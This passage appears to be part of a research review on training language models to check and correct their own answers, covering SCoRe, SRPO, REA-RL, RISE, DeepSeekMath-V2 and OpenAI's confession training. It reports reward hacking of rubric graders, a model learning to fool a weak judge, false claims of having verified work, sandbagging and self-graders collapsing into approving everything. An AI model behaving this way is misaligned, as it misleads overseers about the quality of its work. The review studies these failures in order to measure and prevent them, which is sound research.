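Before models commonly produced long reasoning traces, researchers often studied self-correction by having a model answer each problem twice. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave 500 math problems to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After each answer, whether right or wrong, they gave the model the same instruction, which said that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found.

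Without further training, the model's second attempts were worse than its first. The researchers tried fine-tuning it on its own successful revisions and, separately, on wrong solutions paired with right ones. They also added examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, give the share of wrong first answers the model fixed and the share of right first answers it changed to wrong ones.

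| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
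| SCoRe (described below) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The model trained on both kinds of pairs clearly showed ritual verification. It attempted every problem a second time, but no second attempt corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second attempt made both attempts more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn this reward either by learning to fix mistakes or by learning to answer correctly the first time and then repeat itself. Both strategies can work equally well on the training problems.

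Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first trains the second attempt while penalizing the model for changing how it makes the first, so the model can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and nothing is added if both answers are right or both are wrong.

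After SCoRe training, the model's second attempts went from 11.2 points less accurate than its first attempts to 4.4 points more accurate, a gain of 15.6 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The model did get better at checking, but mostly by learning when to leave an answer alone, which is closer to a drop in false alarms than a rise in error detection.

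The results on programming problems are better evidence that training helps models catch more errors. Another Gemini model fixed about 17% of wrong first attempts before training and 32% after.

It is uncertain how much the bonus contributed. On the 500 math problems, the second attempt was 4.4 points better than the first with the bonus and 2.6 points better without it, a difference of nine problems.

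The bonus could also create a bad incentive. Added to the ordinary rewards for both attempts, it gives

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

If α is above 1, a correct first answer lowers the total reward, so a model trained on that total would do best by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. This doesn't seem to have happened on the math problems, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

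### Rewarding reflection directly

*SRPO*, which cites Kumar's work, also rewards corrections, but adds a reward for form. It trains vision-language models to write a solution, a reflection and then a second solution. The models first imitate about 10,000 examples, and the first solution is wrong in roughly 70% of them. An OpenAI model wrote the reflections in these examples after being given the right answer, which the trained models don't have when they reflect on their own work.

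Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Puts its reasoning in the required format | 0.5 |
| Gets the first answer right | 0.5 |
| Marks the reflection with the required tags | 0.25 |
| Keeps the whole response near a target length | up to 0.1 |
| Keeps a right answer | 0.25 |
| Corrects a wrong answer | 0.5 |
| Leaves a wrong answer wrong | 0 |
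| Spoils a right answer | −0.25 |

The length reward is 0.1 × exp(−2|L − T|/(M − T)), where L is the response's length. The target T and the value M are 2 and 2.5 times the length of the first solution.

The tags and the length are pure form, since an empty reflection can earn both rewards. The last four rows are meant to reward reflection that works, and they reduce to 0.5r₂ − 0.25r₁. Adding the 0.5r₁ for a right first answer gives

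0.25r₁ + 0.5r₂

So the reward for effective reflection is equivalent to an outcome reward that counts the second answer twice as much as the first. Both weights are positive, so a deliberate mistake lowers the reward. But when the first answer is right, an empty reflection that keeps it gets the same reward as a careful one, as in the payoff model.

On five benchmarks, the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5%. A version trained without the last four rewards, so that reflection was rewarded only for its tags and length, averaged 52.0%. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 49.8%, but it hadn't imitated the reflection examples, so the 2.2-point difference between these last two models can't be attributed to the tag and length rewards. A fair comparison would need a model that had imitated the examples and was then trained without any reward for reflection.

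These comparisons also measure only accuracy, not how many wrong first answers the second solution fixed. Two of the printed examples suggest the difference matters. In one, the question gives an angle of 123 degrees and asks for another. The model first argues that the two angles are equal but answers 57. In its reflection, it disputes that they are equal, yet its second solution gives the correct answer, 123. Under the reward, this counts as a corrected error, even though the model argued against the correct answer in its reflection.

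The other example is a chemistry problem. The first solution states that an element has 24 valence electrons, but elements of the kind in the question have at most eight. The reflection calls the reasoning correct and repeats the number in a shorter version of the solution. Two examples can't show how common such reflections are, but *SRPO* presents both as successes.

### Penalizing too few checking words

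Deng and colleagues came closest to comparing a form reward with none. Their reward for reflective words in *REA-RL* is

R = min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of reflective words per token, counting "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", with close clusters counted once. D₀.₂ is the level that a fifth of the training solutions fall below, which was one reflective word per 225 tokens. A solution with one such word per 450 tokens loses 0.5, and a solution with none loses 1. Exceeding D₀.₂ earns nothing, so the model isn't rewarded for adding extra reflective words, as it would be with the bonus for "wait" and "verify" discussed under the incentive argument.

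One of their comparisons adds this penalty while keeping the length reward the same:

| Rewards | Accuracy | Length compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 81.2% | 102% |
| Right answers, brevity | 77.4% | 51% |
| Right answers, brevity, enough reflective words | 82.1% | 72% |

The penalty for too few reflective words raised accuracy by almost five points. Most of this gain restored accuracy lost to the reward for brevity, since the model trained only on right answers was nearly as accurate. A form reward can therefore be useful when another reward pushes a model to drop its checks. Deng and colleagues didn't test the penalty without a reward for brevity.

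The penalty also made solutions about 40% longer, so the gain may have come from the extra text helping in other ways rather than from checking. Beyond a modest minimum, requiring more reflective words brought no visible benefit. With a slightly different length reward, raising the requirement from one reflective word per 225 tokens to one per 157 increased the length from 84% of the original to 97%, while accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%.

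One test by Deng and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much checking after the first answer contributed, though they didn't measure error detection. They used a larger model to find the first answer in each solution, removed the reasoning after it and had the trained model give its final answer. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.5%, so the later text had added only about 0.6 points. A model trained without the penalty, but with a helper model that trimmed repeated answers during training, lost 0.9 points in the same test. These results give no sign that the penalty improved checking after the first answer. It could still have preserved useful checks before that answer, which the test didn't remove.

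### Written grading criteria

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer key, so developers often have another language model grade responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria. If one criterion is whether the response verifies its claims, the rubric could act as a form reward, because a model might satisfy the grader just by adding a sentence such as "All figures above have been verified".

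Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that models quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving, especially early in training. The researchers examined responses with suspiciously high scores, sorted the tricks into types and wrote another rubric to detect them. In later training, a response that failed this rubric could lose the rewards it had earned on all the other criteria. They report that this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs, and let them train for longer.

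Such a veto would act like the penalties for empty checks discussed under the incentive argument. At an error rate of 5%, the grader would need to recognize only about 2% of empty checks to remove their advantage, because a vetoed response loses its whole reward. This assumes the grader never mistakes a real check for an empty one, which is optimistic if the two look alike.

A better grader wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, separates two ways rubric training fails. The grader used in training may credit a response with meeting criteria that other graders mark as unmet. Or the rubric may be poor, so that even a strong grader using it prefers responses that judges without the rubric consider worse. Rewarding a false claim to have checked something is the first kind of failure, and rewarding a real but pointless check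 is the second.

Neither study measured how often models certify their own answers. The closest evidence is still Wang and colleagues' experiment with a reward model that favored displays of diligence.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a model trained with a form reward detects more planted errors than an otherwise identical model trained without it. Deng and colleagues already have almost the right pair of models for this test, which differ only in the penalty for too few reflective words. Training with that penalty took about 80 hours on three graphics processors, so compute is not much of an obstacle.

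Researchers could give both models the planted-error test proposed under the incentive argument, including its control for length. They should also repeat the comparison without a reward for brevity, to find out whether a form reward can teach a model to check or only preserve the checking it already does.

Planted errors alone would not be enough to test whether a model can correct its own mistakes. In Kumar's programming experiment, fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to the 60.6% reached with SCoRe. But when the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% for the fine-tuned model and rose from 52.4% to 64.6% for the one trained with SCoRe. A test that used only other models' errors would have rated the two about equally good at checking.

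## Training models to judge their answers correctly

A verdict reward goes to a model that correctly judges whether an answer is right. Unlike a form reward, it depends on the check's conclusion, and unlike SCoRe's bonus, it doesn't require a better second answer. To give this reward, a trainer has to know whether each answer is right, so most of this research uses math problems with an answer key.

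### Training on verdicts alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested a verdict reward by itself. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on judging answers. They trained copies for just as long on solving problems, with an outcome reward. Each step of the judging runs worked like this:

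1. The model answers each problem in a batch several times, and a program marks the answers against the key.
2. The program discards answers that are malformed, too long or unclear. It also drops problems that the model got wrong every time, because the researchers think the model learns little from judging answers to problems far beyond its ability.
3. From the rest, the program picks answers to many different problems, half of them right and half wrong.
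4. The model sees each problem with its answer and says whether the answer is correct. It earns the reward if its verdict matches the mark.

The equal split between correct and incorrect answers in step 3 prevents the model from earning most of the reward by always giving the same verdict. Without it, a model that solves most of its problems could do well by approving every answer, and a model that fails most of them could do well by rejecting every answer. With equal numbers, a model that does either earns the reward only half the time.

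Chen and colleagues then had the models judge solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often their verdicts were right:

| Model size | Before training | After answer-only training | After verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Answer-only training barely changed the smallest model's ability to judge its answers and made the middle model's worse, but it helped the largest model nearly as much as verdict training did. The advantage of verdict training therefore shrank from 16 points to less than one as model size increased. Three models from one family are too few to tell whether the advantage would disappear in much larger models.

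These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the solutions were right. In Kang's transcripts, the same DeepSeek model's final answers were right 64.4% of the time, though on a somewhat different set of problems. If a similar share were right here, a model that approved every solution would have scored about 64%, slightly more than the smallest model did after verdict training. The smallest model probably didn't approve everything, since nothing in its training encouraged that, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how well it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones.

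The models trained only on verdicts also solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve them, and wrote less:

| Model size | Accuracy, answer-only training | Accuracy, verdict training | Tokens, answer-only training | Tokens, verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

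Accuracy may be similar because judging an answer often means solving the problem again, so verdict training also gives the model practice at solving. The two methods differ more on some individual benchmarks than on average. On AIME 2025, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after verdict training and 18.1% after answer-only training. On Math500, it scored 74.7% after verdict training and 70.9% after answer-only training.

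Chen and colleagues think the solutions are shorter because the models learned to check when something is likely to be wrong and to skip empty checks. That may be part of the reason, but answer-only training could also have made the other models' solutions longer by rewarding long attempts that succeeded, whereas verdict training never rewarded solutions.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best overall, with average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. Mixing both rewards in every step helped only the smallest model.

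### Answer-only training and easy approval

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had earlier combined both rewards in a method called RISE. For every 1,024 problems in a training step, the model gets 128 of its own solutions along with the marking rules, and has to predict each solution's mark. The answer key determines both rewards.

They compared RISE with otherwise identical training that had no verdict reward. The models judged their own solutions to problems from five benchmarks. If a model approved every solution, its share of correct verdicts would equal its share of correct answers, so comparing the first two columns shows how far each model's verdicts differed from blanket approval. The last column shows roughly the share of verdicts each model would have gotten right by rejecting every solution.

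| Model | Answers right | Verdicts right | If it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, answer-only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.5 billion, RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion, answer-only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3 billion, RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion, answer-only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| 7 billion, RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The answer-only models' verdicts on their own answers were only 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than approving every answer would have been. On AIME 2024, 2.1% of the smallest model's answers and 5.0% of its verdicts were correct, so it must have approved nearly all of its wrong answers.

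RISE clearly changed how accurately models judged their own answers. The smallest model's verdict accuracy rose by almost 48 points, although it could have done about as well by calling every answer wrong. It did learn to tell some right answers from wrong ones. On Math500, 54.6% of its answers were right, so calling every answer right would have given 54.6% accuracy and calling every answer wrong 45.4%, but 75.9% of its verdicts were correct. The 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were more accurate on average than either strategy would have been. It must have caught at least 46% of its wrong answers, the share it would have caught if it never rejected a right one.

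When Liu and colleagues had a model practice judging solutions from a finished answer-only model instead of its own current solutions, it solved problems equally well but judged its own answers much less accurately. Practicing on its own current mistakes seems to teach a model to judge itself better than practicing on another model's.

Other studies also find that answer-only training makes models too confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its confidence a worse guide to accuracy. A model trained this way could get much better at math while its claims to have verified an answer become less informative.

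### Judging a whole trace

A model can judge its work from the final answer alone or from the full reasoning trace. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two in 4-billion-parameter models. The researchers first fine-tuned a base model on examples, then gave copies of it reinforcement learning with outcome rewards in one field or in all five at once. Each copy judged its own work in math, coding, science and instruction following:

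| Reinforcement learning | Judging the answer alone | Judging the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Math | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five fields | 73.9 | 58.1 |

All six kinds of training improved judgments based on the answer alone. Judgments of the whole trace got worse after four of them, barely changed after training in science, and improved only after training in tool use. Models that solved more problems tended to judge answers better (a correlation of 0.63) and traces worse (−0.53), but with so few models, these correlations could easily be due to chance.

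The worst result came from the model trained in all five fields, which scored 27.5 when judging its traces on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The researchers suggest that a judge given the trace finds a correct plan, such as "I will output exactly three bullet points", and approves an answer that breaks it. This may happen, but it can't explain that score, because the model followed about 93.5% of the prompts correctly and so could have wrongly approved at most 6.5% of its responses. If the score is the percentage of right verdicts, at least 66% of the verdicts must have rejected good responses or been unusable.

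These errors are therefore mostly false alarms, whereas Liu's answer-only models approved too many answers. Outcome rewards don't reward judgment, so they don't consistently make models stricter or more lenient. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes from its own training runs that these rewards also don't guarantee that the reasoning trace affects the answer.

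Training with tools produced a gain even though it also rewarded only results. The researchers think the model learned to monitor its work by reading what each tool returned. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training a model on the same tasks with the tools' outputs hidden.

### Paying a prover to grade its own proofs

An answer key is little help with proofs, because a proof can reach a true statement through bad logic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training, and the verifier earned

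1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is its own score and s the expert's. It earned nothing if it left out the list of faults or the score.

This reward has a loophole because a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns the full amount even if it invents the faults it lists. Rejecting the proof may still prevent a mistake, but nobody could use the invented faults to correct it.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated the accuracy of the verifier's reports, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by that model's rating raised the average rating of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

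They then trained a prover, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for the self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if not. R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, also written s, while s′ is now the score that the prover gives itself. R_meta rates whether the faults in the self-assessment are real. With the right layout and full marks for any accurate report, the rewards are:

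| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that a proof has failed and another 0.76 for repairing it before finishing, so it has an incentive to look for faults and a stronger one to fix them. It can't gain by deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting the failure, whereas it might if a bonus for improvement were badly weighted.

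The weights also determine how sure a model should be before it approves an answer. Let P be the chance the answer is right. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the expected reward under this formula is P for approving and 0.76P + 0.24(1 − P) for rejecting. Approving has the higher expected reward when P is above one half, which is a sensible threshold.

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme for math answers, with a lower bar for approval. The model writes its answer and verdict together, and gets a reward of 1 if both are right, 0.5 if only the answer is right, 0.25 if only the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. Approving again has an expected reward of P, the probability that the answer is right, but rejecting now has an expected reward of only 0.5P + 0.25(1 − P), so approving is better whenever P is above one third. A model that maximized this reward would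 approve an answer it estimated had a 40% chance of being right. Pan and colleagues wanted to correct overconfidence, and their method may still do so, since training on answers alone sets no threshold for approval.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, according to the mathematicians who marked its work. It relied on a large search, writing many proofs and repeatedly revising them using its own critiques. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

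These results show that a model trained this way can be a strong prover and a useful critic. But we can't tell from them how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues compared the prover with other companies' models, not with a copy trained without that reward.

### Confessing to known faults

OpenAI separates the verdict from the answer even further. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after it answers. In the report, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any doubts. A separate judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

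In this design, a report that finds a fault can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is one harm of checking in the payoff model. The report also can't correct a wrong answer. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior rather than prevent it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model broke its instructions in 30% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 15% of its violations.

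The judge doesn't need to know the truth in advance, so the model could try to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the truth is usually easier to defend than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. Lying about it afterward might also work half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing is more likely to be rewarded than lying.

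In one experiment that supports this, researchers asked a model for letters with a set number of words in each sentence, and used a weak judge that counted badly to reward both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after a sentence regardless of its real length, so the judge became worse at spotting failures. Over the same training, the model came to confess to nearly all of its failures.

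The argument works best for faults the model knows about. A judge can easily confirm a fault once the model points it out, but confirming that an answer has no faults is as hard as checking the whole answer. OpenAI found that nearly all failures to confess came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confession training may therefore greatly reduce false claims of having checked, such as the dishonest coding summaries Anthropic measured, but do much less to reduce unnoticed arithmetic errors.

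Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Reports on good behavior hardly changed. When the model had misbehaved, confessions after training more often included an explicit statement that it had failed an objective. Confessions seemed to get worse only on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In most of those cases, the confession disclosed that the answers were wrong but not why the model had given them.

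### When a model's own verdict becomes its reward

In all the math experiments, an external check determined whether the model's verdict was right. Dash and colleagues removed that check in Soft-SVeRL, their method for tasks without an answer key. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains exactly three bullet points. The model being trained then answered these questions about its own responses, and its answers determined its reward.

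Without further precautions, the model's score on IFEval fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and give two causes. First, a model tends to be overconfident about the kind of response it produces most easily. Second, because the same internal numbers produce both the response and the grade, training can raise the reward either by improving the response or by making the grading more generous, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not favor improving the response.

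They also tried an unchanging copy of the original model as the grader. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.8%, almost exactly where it had started. This suggests that the collapse occurred because the grader changed along with the writer, although this run was only half as long. The result also shows that a stable grader isn't enough to raise the score. With GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, as the grader, the score after 200 steps was 82.4%.

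To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues made three changes:

- The model grades each checklist item several times, which reduces the effect of a single careless verdict.
- It also trains as a grader on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. It labels a recent response itself, but uses it only when its repeated verdicts mostly agree.
- A penalty reduces "yes" verdicts on responses that failed the checklist overall but received some approval.

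Training with three verdicts per item and only the examples with known labels raised the score from 73.9% to 74.8% in 100 steps. A weaker penalty brought it to 75.6%; a penalty that is too strong probably suppresses deserved approval as well. Adding the model's own recent responses brought the score to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts instead of three brought it to 77.0%.

The best version therefore followed about 17 more of the 541 prompts than the original model. This was much better than a collapse, but its score was well below the 84% to 85% that the researchers reached in 500 steps with separate, stronger graders. The stabilized runs also stopped after 100 steps, so they don't show whether the precautions would have kept working for 400 steps. The model still depended on outside judgment, though less of it, because the training used known labels.

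It may seem odd that generous grading does so much damage, since training can survive many wrong marks. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the difference. If a trainer flips each mark at random with probability ε, the expected update to the model is

(1 − 2ε) × the correct update

so with 30% of the marks flipped, the update points in the right direction at 40% of its proper size. The random errors largely cancel out over a large batch. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share of marks by a rule, targeting the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the errors added up and the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

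By this account, a self-grader that favors the same kind of bad response on every problem does more harm than one that approves everything. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so identical grades would give the model no training signal, but a consistent bias makes the favored kind of response more common with each update. The overconfidence that Dash and colleagues describe could easily have this effect.

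Asking the model to compare two answers might reduce what it gains by scoring every answer generously, since adding two points to both scores doesn't change which is higher. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models picked the best of their own solutions more accurately when they scored them in pairs than one at a time, with gains of up to 10% in final accuracy. But they didn't use comparisons to prevent this kind of collapse. A comparison also can't show that both answers are wrong, so it is a poor substitute for checking a single answer.

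### Does the skill carry over to solving?

In most of these experiments, the model judges an answer because it is prompted to. A developer who wants fewer errors needs the model to judge its answers as it works, without being prompted.

Liu and colleagues looked for this in solutions containing words such as "verify" and "recheck". RISE increased the share of such solutions by about one percentage point in the two larger models and barely increased it in the smallest. These solutions were also more accurate than answer-only models' solutions containing such words, by 3.3 points for the smallest model, 1.7 for the middle one and 6.5 for the largest. These differences are larger than the gains in overall accuracy, which fits the idea that the models' checks improved. But the comparison covers only solutions containing those words, and the two versions of each model may have used them on different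 problems.

One example in the RISE paper asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. The answer-only model proposes 222, checks that it is divisible by 2 and 3, and accepts it, even though a multiple of 30 must end in 0. The RISE model proposes 2220 and checks the final zero and the sum of the digits. This check is more thorough, but it had no error to find, and it doesn't test whether a smaller number would work.

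Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. The model trained to judge answers reached the right answer significantly more often than the original model, while training on answers alone helped only marginally. Nobody told the models to look for errors, so this is the best evidence that a skill learned by judging answers can carry over to solving problems.

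A model could succeed on this test by ignoring the opening and solving the problem from scratch, which would discard correct work when the opening had no mistakes. The test can't rule this out because it didn't include matching openings without mistakes. The planted mistakes also came from GPT-4.1, and Kumar's programming experiment showed that a model can improve at fixing another model's errors without improving at fixing its own.

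DeepSeekMath-V2 offers evidence on both sides. Its proofs improved when it could revise them up to seven times using its own assessments, so its judgments helped it solve problems. But it made each assessment in response to a prompt, and the verifier used to train the prover also scored the improvement. In the published training method, the prover starts as a copy of the verifier. If the early prover that overrated its own proofs also started this way, then learning to grade proofs as a separate task was not enough to make it grade its own work honestly while proving.

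A better test would need little beyond Liu's existing models, since each RISE model has a counterpart that differs only in the verdict reward. Researchers could stop both models partway through their own solutions, change a number in half of those solutions, and let the models continue without telling them to check. If the verdict reward improved more than performance on the separate judging task, the RISE models should correct more of the changed numbers than their counterparts do, and leave the unchanged ones alone.

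## Measures that tell a working check from an empty one

To find out whether a model's written checks work, a developer could measure:

1. how many planted errors the model reports, and how many correct drafts it wrongly objects to
2. how many of the reported errors it then repairs
3. whether checking improves its answers more than the same amount of text spent on fresh attempts
4. whether its action log supports the checks it claims to have made
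5. whether detection rises along with checking phrases during training

Researchers have used the first four measures separately, and Kou and colleagues' before-and-after test of OLMo-3 comes close to the fifth. Nobody seems to have applied all five to one model, so the combined protocol is a proposal.

### Detection and false alarms

Kou et al. and Tsui have planted errors at the start of a model's own reply. A fuller test could begin with 1,000 correct draft solutions by the model. In 200, the experimenter changes a number and carries the mistake through to the answer. In the other 800, the experimenter rewords a line without changing its meaning, so that every draft contains an edit. The model then continues each draft without a hint that it may contain an error.

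Suppose three models all write a check nearly every time, but differ in which drafts they flag as wrong:

| Model | Wrong drafts flagged | Right drafts flagged | d′ | Errors among the drafts it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 of 200 (75%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 2.3 | 6% |
| B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0.4 | 19% |
| C | 190 of 200 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) | 0 | 20% |

A's approval is informative and C's is not. Overall, 20% of the drafts were wrong. The error rate was the same among the drafts C approved, but only 6% among those A approved. Counting checks would miss this difference and rate all three models equally, while ranking them by detection rate alone would put C first.

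The sensitivity index d′ assumes that checking gives each draft a suspicion score and that the model flags every draft scoring above some threshold. Wrong drafts should score higher on average, and d′ is the distance between the average scores of wrong and right drafts, measured in standard deviations. If you picked one wrong draft and one right draft at random, A would give the wrong one the higher score about 95% of the time, B about 60% and C 50%, which is chance. These percentages assume that both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread.

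Even with 1,000 drafts, the 95% interval for B's d′ runs from about 0.1 to 0.6, so B's checks might be almost worthless or modestly useful.

The formula also assumes that making a model more willing to object moves its threshold without changing d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models' judgments and found it approximately true. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers weren't already at an extreme, the threshold moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three, by an average of 0.10. The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a fair comparison has to use the same prompt. Some models shifted their threshold too far when told how common each kind of item was, which is a reason not to tell them how many drafts contain errors.

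If a model flags every wrong draft, the formula gives an infinite d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could recognize AI teammates, uses a standard fix of adding 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total. This makes d′ finite, but it can't supply information that the test didn't collect. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. Every model recognized all of its own pairs, so their d′ scores differed only because of false alarms. Planted errors therefore need to be hard enough that no model catches them all.

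Outsiders can't run this test on most commercial models, because the companies don't let users write the beginning of a model's reply. Tsui found two exceptions, both from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% for errors in its own text, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Developers can run the test on any of their own models.

### From detection to repair

A model that notices an error may still fail to fix it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites earlier work that treats detecting and correcting as separate abilities. Suppose that each of the three models repairs 60% of the errors it flags and spoils 25% of the right drafts it flags:

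| Model | Errors repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 88.0% |
| B | 12 | 10 | 80.2% |
| C | 114 | 190 | 72.4% |

C repairs the most errors but ends up with the worst answers, because it started at 80%. Reporting repairs but not spoiled answers would be as misleading as reporting detections but not false alarms.

Experimenters should also count two cases that this table leaves out and the True-Thinking Score does not measure. A model may continue with the right number without mentioning the error, which is a substantive check without a verbalized one. It may also flag an error and leave it in place, which helps only if a person or a program acts on the flag.

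### The same text spent on fresh attempts

A check can catch errors and still be a poor use of text. The simplest alternative is a majority vote among several fresh attempts.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven ways of prompting a model with repeated attempts at the same question. The seven included asking the model to plan, criticize its answer or choose among several attempts. Mirzaei counted all the tokens each method generated, including critiques, and estimated how accurate repeated attempts would have been with the same number of tokens. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two math benchmarks.

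Of the 36 comparisons, none showed a method doing reliably better than repeated attempts, ten showed one doing reliably worse, and 26 were unclear. Only two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. But repeated attempts did better in all 18 comparisons with methods that made the model judge or rewrite its own work.

One of those methods, Self-Refine, has the model criticize and rewrite its answer three times. For five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, it was exactly as accurate as a single attempt. For example, the largest model scored 66.7% on the harder benchmark both with a single attempt, which averaged 543 tokens, and with Self-Refine, which took 2,627. Repeated attempts using that many tokens would have scored about 73.0%. Either the rewriting changed very few answers or it spoiled about as many as it fixed, and counting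 the fixed and spoiled answers would show which.

Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of eight attempts, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer was more accurate by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the largest, the gap was 2 points or less, which could be due to chance.

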